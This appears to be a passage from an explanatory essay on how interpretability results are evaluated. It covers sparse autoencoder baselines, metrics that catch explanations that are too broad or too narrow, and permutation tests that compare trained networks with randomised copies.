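The paper's abstract reports that the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and neither baseline does equally well on both tasks. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

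The version whose directions stay near their start is also not completely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ to any direction at right angles to that starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so each feature could move a long way towards something meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range, but this rules out only a complete match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, which is better evidence for their case.

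The interpretability scores are similarly mixed. To produce them, a language model read a feature's description and predicted which of 100 passages would activate it. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose directions stay near their starting values. But this task depends on when a feature is active, which the second autoencoder could still learn. When the researchers randomised the activation patterns themselves, the scores fell sharply, and only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7.

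The editing results were less reassuring. On layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, whether trained or largely random, so a score of 0.51 there would be almost no evidence of a new autoencoder's quality. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and their results fit that narrower conclusion.

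### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A description can also get a high score because the metric overlooks certain errors. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brings the evaluation methods of 19 studies into one framework. In this framework, a metric compares two lists for a set of inputs, one recording how strongly each input activates the unit and the other recording whether the description applies to that input.

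Suppose a unit responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" fits every image that activates the unit, so it seems perfect to anyone who looks only at the strongest examples. The framework defines recall as the share of activating inputs that fit the description, and precision as the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the unit. "Animal" therefore has perfect recall, while "dog" has perfect precision even though the unit also responds to the cat.

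Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into tests. The Missing Labels Test removes a random half of the labels from a correct description, which makes it too narrow. The Extra Labels Test makes the description too broad. A reliable metric should give a clearly lower score in both cases.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 images activate a unit, and a description applies to exactly those 10. We can remove the description's label from five of them, or wrongly add it to ten other images. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of images that both activate the unit and have the label, divided by the number that do at least one.

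| | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct description | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five labels missing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| Ten extra labels | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Accuracy hardly changes because hundreds of images neither match the description nor activate the unit, and these all count as correct. IoU falls by half in both cases.

Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Those that failed include recall, the area under the ROC curve, and the difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept. Correlation also failed when researchers computed it only on the strongest examples and a random sample of the rest, a common way to save effort.

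These failures affect how one reads a gallery of natural examples, because someone who names a unit from its top nine photographs has tested only recall, meaning whether the name fits those photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues also class the two-photograph task of Zimmermann and colleagues as closely related to the area under the ROC curve. Viewers in that task never write a description, so the tests apply to it only indirectly, but a viewer could likewise succeed with too broad an idea of the unit.

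Better metrics would not solve the problem with random networks. If a feature in an untrained transformer responds only to the word *papers*, the description "the word *papers*" has a perfect IoU. That score correctly measures how well the description fits, but not whether training contributed to the feature.

### Comparing a score with many random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

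*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation of a network as a hypothesis and test it against chance in a similar spirit. The researcher first chooses a score for how well the explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe. They then randomise the network $B$ times, apply the whole method to each random network, and count how many score at least as high as the trained one. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ is the score of random network $b$, the p-value is

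$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b : T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

If 4 of 99 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is $p=(4+1)/(99+1)=0.05$. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were another random network, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 5 per cent chance of being in the top five.

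The paper applies the test to BERT, an early language model, using 100 random copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through the random layers.

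The result depends on how one randomises the network. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything to them. One can also randomise a single block or use a partly trained copy. The paper recommends reporting which kind of randomisation was used, since a method may beat one kind of random network but not another.

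The number of random networks limits how strong the evidence can be. With 19, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) met the same limit in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, where they fine-tuned a language model four times and compared the resulting change with the differences between the runs. The change was clearly larger, but four runs can't give a p-value below 1/5, however large the effect. They therefore rely on the size of the change and on having repeated the experiment with a second model.

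Adding random networks takes little compute for probes but much more for sparse autoencoders, because each network needs its own autoencoders. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one graphics processor for each version of their largest model, so 19 random versions would take about 55 days. Their smallest model took about an hour per version. Testing more features from the same random network is no substitute for testing more networks, because those features all share one set of random weights.

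A small p-value shows that an explanation fits the trained network better than chance, but not that it is the only explanation that does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. The explanation that the first component controls the output fits perfectly, and so does the explanation that the second one does. Comparing either explanation with random networks doesn't show which is right. To find out, one has to intervene on the components, for instance by switching the first one on when the input is off.

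When someone tests many units, some meaningless ones will pass by chance, as with the salmon's brain regions and the false stories that Casper warned about. One remedy is to apply the same selection to the random networks. An author who prints the six most readable of 512 channels can also pick the six most readable from each random network and compare the groups' average scores. With 19 random networks, the printed six would need a higher average than every random six to reach $p=0.05$. For feature visualisations, this would test both whether the pictures depend on training and whether they look good only because of the selection.
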